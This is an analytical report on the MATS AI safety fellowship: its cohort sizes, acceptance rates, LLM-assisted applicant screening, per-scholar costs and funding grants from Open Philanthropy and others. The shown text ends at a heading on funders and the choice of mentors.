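# Cohort sizes, acceptance rates, costs and alumni careers of the MATS AI safety program

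## What MATS is and how many people each cohort took

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers for two to three months of full-time work. It grew out of a trial that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran in late 2021, and it now has offices in Berkeley, California, and in London. Some alumni have founded safety organizations, such as Apollo Research and Timaeus, and others work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS reported 631 participants to date on its homepage in September 2026. Most other figures about the program also come from MATS, which has not always counted in the same way.

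### What a scholar gets

A scholar (MATS has said "fellow" since about 2025) spends the program on a research project under a mentor, who typically works at an AI company, a nonprofit lab, a university or a government institute. Mentors give at least an hour a week, and some give much more. MATS provides a desk in a shared office, housing in Berkeley or a housing allowance in London, lunches and dinners, travel, a stipend and a computing budget. Most scholars also meet weekly with a research manager on MATS's staff, who helps them scope the project and clear obstacles. MATS tried out research managers in autumn 2023 with the scholars of one mentor, Ethan Perez, and then made them the main form of staff support. Scholars in earlier cohorts could choose to see a coach.

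The program has had up to three phases, and in 2022 the first was online training. The call for applicants, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, described four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week trial project with a mentor. Successful scholars would then go to Berkeley for eight weeks. In Summer 2023 the training phase lasted a month and centered on a general course on AI alignment. MATS dropped the general training phase the following winter, but Neel Nanda kept one of his own, from which he picks his scholars. He mentors a large group in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. For Summer 2026 he planned to take about 32 people into five weeks of online work and about 8 of them into the main program.

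The research phase, the main part of the program, lasted eight weeks through 2023, ten in Winter 2023-24, twelve in Summer 2026 and ten again in Autumn 2026. Scholars write a research plan midway and usually present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for an optional extension to continue their projects with further funding. The extension lasted about four months in the early rounds, while *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the call for Summer 2025, offered six to twelve months. MATS's *Summer 2025* page puts the acceptance rate for the extension at roughly 80%.

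### Names and cohort numbers

MATS started as SERI MATS, with the initials standing for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. By the time of *Apply to MATS 7.0*, the call for applications for Winter 2024-25, it was the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, and it is now Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. It became an independent nonprofit around the Summer 2024 cohort.

MATS also numbers its rounds, from 1.0 for the trial and 2.0 for Summer 2022 up to 11.0 for Autumn 2026. A label ending in .1 means that round's extension, so *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* is about 5.1, the continuation of Winter 2023-24. Cohort counts are less consistent than these labels because only some include the trial. MATS's *Summer 2022* page calls that round the first full-scale program, while the call for the same round had described it as the second iteration. On the funding site Manifund, MATS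 reported having run five cohorts "including two extension programs" when its latest main round was 4.0. That count must leave out the trial, since the three main rounds from 2.0 to 4.0 and the two extensions already make five.

### The cohorts one by one

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor in the trial, and no other figures are available for it. The summer 2022 cohort had 31 scholars and 7 mentors. According to MATS's Manifund page, the program grew from 30 scholars and 5 mentors to 60 scholars and 15 mentors, and the earlier figures are probably a loose description of the summer 2022 cohort.

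No good source gives the number of scholars in Winter 2022-23, which is the worst gap in the data for the full-sized rounds. SERI advertised 17 mentors for it. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles information from other sources, lists a running total of 213 scholars after the first five cohorts. Subtracting 31 for Summer 2022, 60 for Summer 2023 and 63 for Winter 2023-24 leaves 59 for the trial and Winter 2022-23 together. The trial had a single mentor, so most of the 59 were presumably in the winter cohort. This estimate is weak because it relies on a second-hand total whose definition is unknown.

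From 2024 on, published figures are available for the summer cohorts but mostly not for the winter ones. MATS's *Guang-Yuan Hao* alumni page gives approximately 90 scholars and 40 mentors for Summer 2024. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account, also gives 40 mentors. For Winter 2024-25, *MATS mentor selection* mentions an expected intake of 80 scholars, though 87 prospective mentors had asked for a total of 223. MATS later put its last two programs at roughly 80 to 90 scholars, so the actual intake seems to have been close to the plan.

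MATS's *Winter 2026* page gives no headcount. The nearest substitute is the number of people mentors rated, which appears in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data. Its section *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on a coding test with mentors' later ratings of 76 people in Winter 2024-25, 106 in Summer 2025 and 93 in Winter 2026. These figures only approximate cohort size. The Summer 2025 figure is 8% above the official count of 98, and the Winter 2024-25 figure is 5% below the planned 80. If the Winter 2026 figure is off by a similar amount, the cohort had between 86 and 98 people.

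Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, which summarizes MATS's own page, lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for Summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* reports about 120 offers and a waiting list of about 63 applicants. Both sources give the number of places, and the number of people who attended may differ by a few. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page gives the dates of the latest round but not the number of fellows.

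| Cohort | Research phase | Scholars | Mentors | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, trial | from late 2021 | no figure | 1 | SERI |
| 2.0, Summer 2022 | Jul 25 to Sep 16, 2022 | 31 | 7 | MATS |
| 3.0, Winter 2022-23 | Jan 3 to Feb 24, 2023 | no figure | 17 advertised | SERI |
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | Jul 10 to Sep 1, 2023 | 60 | 15 | MATS |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | Jan 8 to Mar 15, 2024 | 63 | 20 or 23 | MATS |
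| 6.0, Summer 2024 | ten weeks, summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | MATS |
| 7.0, Winter 2024-25 | Jan 6 to Mar 14, 2025 | 80 planned | no figure | *MATS mentor selection* |
| 8.0, Summer 2025 | Jun 16 to Aug 22, 2025 | 98 | 57 | MATS |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | early 2026 | no figure (mentors rated 93) | no figure | *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* |
| 10.0, Summer 2026 | June to August 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | Longterm Wiki |
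| 11.0, Autumn 2026 | Sep 28 to Dec 4, 2026 | no figure | no figure | none |

Mentor numbers have grown much faster than scholar numbers, so the ratio fell from four scholars per mentor in Summer 2023 to 1.2 in Summer 2026. Many mentors work in teams that share a group of scholars, so the lower ratio does not mean that each scholar has a mentor almost to themselves.

### What changes a count

The size of the Summer 2023 cohort depends on who is counted. MATS admitted 69 people to the training phase. Two mentors then filtered their groups again, and 60 people went on to the research phase, 50 in Berkeley and 10 remotely. The table uses 60 because the research phase is the part that every cohort has had.

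The same choice matters more for Winter 2023-24. That cohort's 63 scholars include 5 who were fully remote and 10 of the 30 people admitted to Nanda's training phase. Counting the other 20 trainees as participants would bring the total to 83.

Extensions contain no new people, so adding them to the main cohorts counts some scholars twice. The 5.1 extension had 36 scholars, and adding them to the 63 in 5.0 would give 99 for a round that only 63 people attended. This mistake is easy to make when data is sorted by cohort label. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the 2026 analysis, lists each respondent to an alumni survey under the latest cohort they attended, and 54 of the 106 respondents are listed under an extension (.1) label.

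Some people also return for a second full round. Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, was a scholar under John Wentworth in Summer 2022 and under Nate Soares the following winter, so he counts twice in the table. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, was in 3.0 and 3.1 but counts only once because 3.1 was an extension of 3.0.

MATS also gave inconsistent mentor counts for Winter 2023-24. It reported 20 in one place and 23 in another, where it named 7 returning mentors and 16 new ones. It did not explain the difference. Three of the 23 may have ended up with no scholars, as had happened the summer before to a mentor who found no applicant good enough.

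### Does the table add up to 631?

The cohort sizes in the table add up to 694, which is 63 more than MATS's total of 631 participants by September 2026. That total very likely excludes the autumn round, which started on September 28. The six rounds with a published headcount account for 462 people (31 + 60 + 63 + 90 + 98 + 120). Winter 2024-25 and Winter 2026 add about 173, using the 80 places planned for the first and the 93 participants whom mentors rated in the second. These eight rounds already exceed MATS's total, before adding the 59 people estimated by subtraction for the trial and Winter 2022-23 together.

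The most likely reason is that 631 is a number of people, while the table's total is a number of places. MATS says that 631 researchers have participated, so someone who came twice would count once. For this to explain the whole gap, returning scholars would have to hold about one place in eleven, which seems high but not absurd for a program that welcomes repeat applicants. MATS has not published the number of returning scholars, so outsiders can't check. Some of the gap could equally come from the uncertain figures of 59 and 93, or from a Summer 2026 cohort that fell short of 120.

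MATS's earlier totals give limited evidence of how the surplus of 63 places arose. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave 446 fellows over four years, while the table has 481 places up to and including Summer 2025, so 35 of the surplus places had built up by then. In January 2026 *Applying to MATS* said "over 500", which fits if MATS had just added the winter cohort. By September the total had reached 631. That is 185 more people than the earlier 446, but the two cohorts in that period had about 213 places, which adds about 28 to the surplus. The surplus therefore built up gradually, as it would if some scholars returned for later cohorts.

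In November 2024 MATS reported a total of 344 scholars on its homepage, but the cohorts in the table add up to only 303 places by then. Going from 344 to 446 would mean 102 new people in a year when two cohorts took about 178. Returning scholars cannot plausibly explain that gap, so MATS must have changed what it counts. Perhaps the 344 included people who did only the training phase. There were 9 of them in Summer 2023 and 20 in Nanda's group the next winter, and the 2022 rounds also had a training phase. Whatever the reason, a growth curve drawn through both totals would be misleading.

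### How fast the program has grown

Cohort sizes are a safer basis for measuring growth, and comparing only summer cohorts avoids the gaps in the winter figures. The summer intake rose from 31 in 2022 to about 120 in 2026, or 40% a year ((120/31)^(1/4) = 1.40). From 2023, when the intake was 60, it grew 26% a year ((120/60)^(1/3) = 1.26). The first rate is higher because the intake nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023. The 26% rate better reflects recent years, and the latest increase, from 98 to about 120, was 22%.

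The growth rate depends on the starting count as well as the starting year. Using the 69 trainees of Summer 2023 as the base gives 20% a year instead of 26%, but that compares a training phase with a research phase.

Growth per cohort also understates MATS's growth in 2026, because the program added a cohort that year. MATS had about 153 places in 2024 and about 178 in 2025, a rise of 16%. The winter and summer cohorts of 2026 had about 213 places together. MATS then added its first autumn cohort, part of what *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes as a shift to three fellowships a year. If that cohort was as large as the winter one, 2026 had about 306 places, some 70% more than 2025.

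## How to work out the acceptance rate

MATS took about 15% of its applicants in 2023 and about 6% in Summer 2026. The acceptance rate is the number of people admitted divided by the number who applied, but both numbers can be counted in different ways. Some counts of applicants include everyone who started an application, and others include only those who finished. "Admitted" can mean let into a training phase, offered a place, or present in the research phase. Changing only the applicant count moves the Summer 2025 rate from 4% to 7%.

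### Started or completed applications

The Summer 2025 application had a general form followed by applications to particular mentors, and many people stopped after the form. MATS says it accepted 4.3% of everyone who filled in the form and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The cohort had 98 scholars, so the lower rate implies that about 2,280 people filled in the form (98/0.043).

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned *MATS fellow selection*, lists 1,454 completed applications for the same cohort. That gives an acceptance rate of 6.7% (98/1,454), which rounds to MATS's 7%. If both counts are right, more than 800 people started an application but didn't finish it.

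In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd gave much the same rates and suggested focusing on the 7%. That rate is the better guide for anyone who intends to finish the application, since people who never applied to a mentor had no chance of a place. The lower rate makes MATS look more exclusive. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, called the program's admission rate nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Harvard admits about 4%, so the comparison only works if you count unfinished applications.

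### Training phase, offer or research phase

Summer 2023 had 461 applicants. Counting the 69 people in the training phase gives an acceptance rate of 15% (69/461), which is the figure MATS published. Counting the 60 in the research phase gives 13% (60/461).

MATS also reported 15% for Winter 2023-24, but this time it counted the 63 people in the research phase, out of 429 applicants (63/429 = 14.7%). The two published figures match only because they refer to different stages. The research-phase rate rose from 13% to 15%, and the first-admission rate rose from 15% to 19% (83/429, including the 20 people who did only Neel Nanda's training phase).

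Counting offers gives a slightly higher acceptance rate than counting filled places, because some applicants decline. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one such case. For Summer 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, counts 126 offers, while MATS's *Summer 2026* page reports 120 fellows.

### The rate for each cohort

Before Summer 2024, MATS announced that it had 1,220 applicants and expected to accept 3 to 5% of them, or 37 to 61 people, a rate it compared to MIT's. The cohort had about 90 scholars, 7% of the 1,220 applicants or 8% of the 1,184 completed applications in the unsigned analysis. MATS was short of money when it made the forecast and later said it needed no more funding for that cohort, which probably explains why it accepted more people than it had expected.

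For Summer 2026, dividing about 120 places by 2,210 completed applications gives an acceptance rate of 5.4%. Seven people appear twice in that count, so there were 2,203 applicants. Dividing the 126 offers by 2,203 gives 5.7%. Both "about 5%" and "about 6%" are therefore fair descriptions of the rate.

| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | Rate | Source of the applicant count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
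| Summer 2022 | no figure | 31 | 33% | none; MATS gave only the rate |
| Winter 2022-23 | no figure | no figure | no figure | none |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13% | MATS |
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 15% | MATS |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 8% | unsigned analysis |
| Winter 2024-25 | 878 | 80 planned | 9% | unsigned analysis |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% | unsigned analysis |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 93 rated by mentors | 7% | unsigned analysis |
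| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% | unsigned analysis |

MATS's own figures support two of the five unsigned applicant counts. The count of 1,184 for Summer 2024 is within 3% of MATS's figure of 1,220, and the count of 1,454 for Summer 2025 is consistent with MATS's reported acceptance rate of 7%. The other three counts can't be checked this way.

The fall in the acceptance rate from 7% in summer 2025 to 6% in summer 2026 may only reflect a change in what counted as an application. In 2025, a completed application included applications to mentors. In 2026, applicants chose mentors only after MATS had screened them, so the total of 2,203 applicants includes people who never reached that stage. The closest equivalent for 2025 is probably the roughly 2,280 people who filled in the general form. On that basis, the number of applicants hardly changed, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3%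 to 5.7%.

### Why a mentor's rate is not an applicant's chance

Acceptance rates vary much more between mentors than between cohorts. Individual mentors' rates ranged from 0 to 31% in Summer 2023 and from 2.6% to 33% the following winter. The mentor with the 0% rate found no applicant good enough. Otherwise, a mentor's rate depends on how many places they have and how many people apply. One place for 38 applicants gives a rate of 2.6%, and one place for three applicants gives 33%.

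MATS set the number of places in those cohorts. It gave each place to the mentor with whom it thought another scholar would do the most good, so an experienced mentor might get four before a newer one got any. The number of applicants depends partly on what a mentor asks for. In some streams (groups of scholars who share a research agenda and one or more mentors), mentors want solid Python programming, which many applicants have. In one stream on MATS's Summer 2026 page, they want skill in both philosophy and mathematics, a much rarer combination.

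People can apply to as many MATS mentors as they like, according to the program's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, so none of these rates is an applicant's chance of getting into MATS. Suppose that 300 people each apply to four out of ten mentors, and each mentor accepts three. The average mentor gets 120 applications and accepts 2.5% of them (3/120), but 30 of the 300 people get in, which is 10%.

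Multiplying a mentor's rate by the number of applications doesn't give a reliable answer either, because strong applicants get several offers. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports interviews with twelve mentors and acceptances from five, which was unusual. MATS lets such applicants choose between their offers, so the five acceptances fill at most one place.

Rates for research tracks, the broad areas into which MATS groups its streams, have the same problem. In Summer 2026, applicants could select several tracks, so the offers listed under the five tracks add up to 186, although only 126 people received an offer.

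### How MATS chooses scholars

At first, MATS let mentors choose most of the applicants, using difficult questions and tasks they set themselves. MATS argued that experienced researchers could judge applicants for their projects better than its staff could, and that hard questions were needed to tell the best applicants apart. Nanda still selects this way, asking applicants to spend about ten hours on a small interpretability project and present their findings.

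For Winter 2023-24, MATS hired CodeSignal, a testing company, to test applicants' general programming ability and save mentors time. But MATS could only afford to test 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. Among accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, though some applicants with perfect scores didn't get in.

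*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, also part of the unsigned analysis, says that mentors and their streams reviewed their own applicants through Summer 2025. MATS added some central review for Winter 2026 and put all applicants through a central process for Summer 2026. Summer 2026 applicants first filled out a general form, which should take one to two hours according to *Applying to MATS*. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

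An LLM also scored the remaining applications. For empirical research, the largest track, the score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. MATS reduced the research part for people whose experience was less relevant to the streams they wanted, multiplying it by 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.6 for a distant one. Someone with 8 on every part would get 8.0 overall with directly relevant experience and 6.4 with experience in a distant field. That is a substantial penalty for newcomers, yet in its call for Winter 2027 MATS welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning.

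Mentors took over again at the last stage, with work tests and interviews.

| Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The scoring removed more people than any other step. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that about 600 people advanced on their score and mentions other routes, which may account for the rest of the 804 who reached mentors. Of those 804, 126 (16%) received an offer. This is close to the overall acceptance rate in 2023, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 16% leaves out the nearly two-thirds of applicants MATS had already removed.

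There is little evidence that any of these methods predicts who will do well. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts, in which a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one on the coding test 70 to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. The test may still be useful, because mentors rated only people who were admitted, and low scorers who were rejected might have struggled. Other parts of the application predicted ratings somewhat better. In *MATS fellow selection*, application data together accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in Winter 2024-25, 34% in Summer 2025 and 26% in Winter 2026.

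### Why the filter is severe

MATS gives two main reasons for being so selective. The first is that it expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people, so it wants a process that can distinguish among the strongest applicants. The second reason is that mentors have little time. In a survey of the Winter 2023-24 mentors, 95% said one more scholar would have taken time from their own projects. MATS would therefore rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Funding also limited the number of places that winter.

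When the acceptance rate was about 15%, Kidd wrote that the applicants MATS rejected included very proficient researchers and engineers. He later told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that MATS picks the best people, not those it could improve the most. That policy makes sense if the aim is to produce research leaders quickly. It also means some scholars would probably have done well without MATS, which matters when judging what the program adds.

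MATS acknowledges that a demanding application discourages some promising people from applying. Nobody knows how many, because they aren't counted. Their absence raises the acceptance rate. If a longer application halved the number of applicants while the number of places stayed the same, the rate would double and the program would look easier to get into.

### What a falling rate shows about quality

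A lower rate means a higher standard only if the mix of applicants stays the same. If 500 more people with no realistic chance had applied for Summer 2026, the rate would have dropped from 5.7% to 4.7% (126/2,703), but the same people would have received offers. This matters in practice because MATS expected its wider advertising for Summer 2023 to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat.

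Adding up the applicants from each cohort would also overstate how many people have applied, because some apply more than once. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the Summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before.

There is some evidence that applicants' credentials did not get weaker. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in Summer 2024 to 28% in Winter 2026, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The reported share then fell to 8% for Summer 2026, but the education categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may be a data error.

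Mentors' ratings come closest to measuring the people admitted directly, and they barely changed. The averages in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* are 7.2 out of 10 for Summer 2024, 7.3 for Winter 2024-25, 7.2 for Summer 2025 and 7.5 for Winter 2026. MATS has said that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability have consistently risen, but the first three averages show no clear rise. Steady ratings don't prove that quality was steady, because the mentors change from one cohort to the next and may come to expect more as scholars improve.

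Some critics accept that recent scholars may be better at machine learning but think they understand less about why AI could be dangerous. MATS disputes how common this is but agrees that its mentors increasingly look for research skill over knowledge of AI safety strategy. Mentors' ratings can't settle the argument, even though they cover technical skill, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. *MATS fellow selection* found that mentors who rate a scholar highly on one of these tend to rate them highly on all three.

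## What a place costs and who pays for it

MATS has estimated that adding one scholar costs between $22,400 and $35,000. The average cost of a place in 2024, including staff, was probably between $31,000 and $39,000. MATS has since raised what it offers, and by September 2026 the stipend and computing budget alone came to $39,000 per scholar. Almost all of the program's money in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

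The marginal cost of a place is the extra spending for one more scholar, mainly on a stipend, housing, food, travel and computing. The average cost is all spending on a cohort, including staff, divided by the number of scholars. A donor who wants to pay for an extra place needs to know the marginal cost, while someone judging whether the whole program is worth its budget needs the average.

### MATS's published figures

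MATS gave three figures on its Manifund page, and Kidd gave a fourth while raising money for Summer 2025.

| Date of figure | Cohort | Cost per scholar | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none named | about $35,000 | the whole program, without staff time |
| 2024 | Winter 2023-24 | $22,400 | extra scholars, worked out afterwards |
| 2024 | Summer 2024 | $24,400 | an extra scholar, forecast |
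| 2024 | Summer 2025 | $35,000 | an extra scholar, forecast |

Only the $22,400 figure comes from actual spending. Past donors paid about $190,000 for 8.5 extra scholars. The two forecasts were estimates for donors of what an extra place in the next cohort would cost. The 2023 figure is for one scholar "through the entirety of the program", so it may include the training phase or the extension. It may also include a share of the office rent, which one more scholar would barely raise.

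MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for Winter 2023-24, but it also lengthened the research phase from eight weeks to ten. A full stipend therefore fell by only $800, from $12,800 (8 × 40 × $40) to $12,000 (10 × 40 × $30), which explains little of the drop from $35,000 to $22,400.

The two lower figures may leave out stipends, which a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid as grants at the time. Adding $12,000 for the stipend turns $22,400 into $34,400 and $24,400 into $36,400, both close to $35,000. MATS published no breakdown, so this is a guess. If it is right, the cost of an extra scholar hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and the $22,400 figure leaves out about a third of that cost.

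### A current estimate

In September 2026 MATS offered a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week for computing. Over 12 weeks, the stipend comes to $15,000 and the computing to $24,000, for a total of $39,000. The Autumn 2026 round lasted only ten weeks, so the total at the same rates is $32,500. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists the rates as $5,000 and $8,000 a month, which matches if a month is four weeks.

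MATS offers these sums but may spend less. Someone working on AI governance may need little computing, and a fellow who used none would cost $24,000 less. Donated computing reduces the cost only slightly. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, which lists donations since 2024, values OpenAI's March 2026 gift of ChatGPT and Codex access at $120,000, or $1,000 for each of the 120 fellows of Summer 2026.

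A place also includes housing, food, travel and office space, but MATS doesn't publish what these cost. The 2023 figure of $35,000 gives a rough estimate. Subtracting the $12,800 stipend leaves $22,200 for everything else except staff, including scholars' computing that year. Adding the 2026 stipend brings the total to about $37,000, and adding the full computing budget brings it to about $61,000. The marginal cost for Summer 2026 was probably between those two totals, although four more weeks of housing and food would raise it.

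### The average cost in 2024

MATS Research Inc. (tax number 99-0648563), the nonprofit that runs the program, spent $2,926,442 in 2024, according to its tax filing as shown on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. The two cohorts that year had about 153 places, so the average was about $19,100 per place. The 2024 filing is the first detailed one, because for 2023 MATS filed only the short notice that very small nonprofits use.

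That is too low to be right, because it includes staff costs but is still below MATS's lowest figure for the cost of an extra scholar. Staff pay and benefits alone were $1.28 million, or $8,400 per place.

Part of the missing money is stipends. The filing shows no grants to individuals, which makes sense if AI Safety Support was still paying the stipends. Assuming the $30 rate still applied in the summer, adding $12,000 per scholar raises the average to $31,100.

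The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) probably paid some of the other bills. As MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024, it held the program's money before MATS had its own nonprofit. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), BERI received $2,641,368 for MATS just before the winter cohort. BERI passed $1.5 million to MATS during 2024. If it spent the other $1.14 million directly on the winter cohort, the average rises to $38,600. That figure is probably too high, since BERI sent MATS another $450,000 in 2025.

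The filing also lists $1.02 million under general programs and events for alumni, which may not belong in the cost of a place. Leaving it out would lower these averages by $6,700.

Open Philanthropy made two grants, each covering both the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 cohorts. One gave $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024), and the other gave $3,382,029 to MATS Research (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). Together they come to about $33,900 for each of the roughly 170 places, which is within the range from the tax filing, though other donors also contributed. The AI Safety Support grant alone comes to about $14,000 per place, roughly what you would expect if most of it went on stipends.

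A year's income is a poor guide to what MATS spent on that year's places. MATS took in $6.3 million in 2024 but had spent less than half of it by the end of the year, with the next cohort due to start on January 6. In 2025 it received about $20.9 million in cash, or $117,000 for each of that year's 178 places, but much of that money must have been for later cohorts.

Extensions can cost more than the research phase. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (October 2024) provided $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, or at least about $71,000 per person.

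### The stipend cut

MATS cut the stipend after asking alumni the lowest hourly rate they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50, and 35% would have attended for nothing. Among the others, the average was $21.79. MATS chose $30 because it would have been enough for 85% of those surveyed and was still more than comparable academic programs paid. To explain their low answers, some alumni cited savings, other funding, a job to return to, the free housing and food, or an expectation of low pay while changing careers.

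The survey suffers from survivorship bias, as MATS acknowledges, because anyone who found the stipend too low never joined and so is not among the alumni. MATS replies correctly that this would be true at any stipend, but that also means a survey of alumni can't show how many good applicants a lower stipend puts off. MATS would learn more by asking people who turned down an offer.

Even taken at face value, the survey implies that 15% of alumni would not have come for $30 an hour. They probably had the best-paid alternatives, and could include some of the exceptional people from whom MATS expects most of its impact. Applications fell 7% in the first round at the new rate, but other things also changed. MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend.

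MATS says that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour meant it could accept about 18 more scholars. At $30, stipends for 63 scholars cost $756,000 over ten 40-hour weeks. The same money would have paid for 47 scholars at $40, so the cut added 16 places. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* (2023) records a grant of $732,631 for that winter, which covers 45 stipends at the old rate. That is 18 fewer than the 63 scholars who took part, which matches MATS's figure more closely.

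Both calculations assume that money was available for extra scholars' other costs, such as housing, meals and desks. If instead the whole budget was fixed and $22,400 was the full cost of a scholar, including the stipend, each scholar would have cost $26,400 at the old stipend rate. The money for 63 scholars would then have paid for 53, so the stipend cut would have added only about 10 places.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

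Open Philanthropy funded every cohort from the trial to Winter 2024-25, but the money went through four organizations. BERI and AI Safety Support received most of it before MATS had its own nonprofit. Conjecture, an AI company, provided office space and operations support for extensions in London; Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) describes the grant for the third cohort's extension. The MATS nonprofit, MATS Research, received its first award in June 2024. Some of the grants appear on the website of Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

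The cost of a place is easy to underestimate because a cohort can be funded by more than one grant. For Summer 2023, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840, or about $20,700 for each of the 60 scholars. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) shows another $428,942 for the same cohort, which brings the total to about $27,800 per scholar.

MATS's donation list confirms the awards that MATS Research received directly in 2024. Payments of $3,000,000 and $382,029 add up to the June award. A $660,000 payment on December 30 matches the award in Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024).

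| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | BERI | 1.0, trial | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Apr 2022 | BERI | 2.0 | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2022 | Conjecture | London extension, probably of 2.0 | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | AI Safety Support | 3.0 | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Apr 2023 | Conjecture | London extension of 3.0 | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
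| Jun 2023 | AI Safety Support | 4.0 | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2023 | BERI | 4.0 | $428,942 | Good Ventures |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Support | 5.0 | $732,631 | Good Ventures |
| Nov 2023 | BERI | MATS, no cohort named | $2,641,368 | Good Ventures |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | 6.0 and 7.0 | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2024 | MATS Research | 6.0 and 7.0 | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
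| Oct 2024 | AI Safety Support | extension | $709,567 | Good Ventures |
| Dec 2024 | MATS Research | research costs of 7.0 | $660,000 | Good Ventures |

The awards total $15.6 million. AI Safety Support received $6.6 million of that (42%), BERI $4.3 million (27%), MATS Research $4.0 million (26%) and Conjecture $0.7 million (4%). Someone who searched only for grants to MATS Research would miss about three quarters of the money.

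Dividing a grant by the number of scholars in the next cohort can also mislead. The two awards of November 2023 come to $53,600 for each of the 63 scholars that winter. But MATS reported on Manifund that a recent Open Philanthropy grant covered 12 months of its running costs, without paying for another cohort. If that grant was part of the BERI award, some of the money paid for running MATS long after the winter cohort had left.

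The table leaves out two 2025 grants, totaling $2,321,550, that Open Philanthropy lists for research by the Winter 2024-25 cohort. One may be the $660,000 grant already in the table, and no payment in MATS's 2025 list matches the other.

That list does show far larger donations for 2025. MATS received $4.6 million from Good Ventures in May, $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving in July and another $3.6 million in September. These payments total $20.0 million, more than everything in the table. MATS doesn't say which cohorts they were for. The list has no cash donations for 2026, only the gift from OpenAI, but MATS may not have needed another large grant so soon after these.

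### Other donors

The remaining donors gave much less. The largest of these in 2024 was Founders Pledge, which gave $584,000. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000, about 1% of the year's cash, and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $68,294. BERI paid MATS $1.95 million over the two years, but this was probably Open Philanthropy money passed through BERI, so adding it to the table would count it twice.

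The list appears complete for 2024. Its cash donations add up to $6,248,394, which is $59,999 less than the income on the tax filing. The filing shows that others still owed MATS $60,000 at the end of the year, which accounts for the gap.

The AI-written summary in Impala Digital's online profile *MATS RESEARCH INC* wrongly says that no funder provided half of MATS's revenue in 2024. Open Philanthropy's direct payments made up 64% of that revenue. In 2025, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together supplied 96% of the cash.

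Donors on Manifund had paid for about 11 extra scholars by late 2024. At MATS's own prices, that is roughly $250,000 (8.5 × $22,400 + 2.5 × $24,400). The donation list shows less than $19,000 from Manifund, probably because most of the money arrived through BERI or before the list begins. Funders also support MATS scholars in ways that don't appear in MATS's accounts. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, has funded alumni doing independent research.

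### Funders and the choice of mentors

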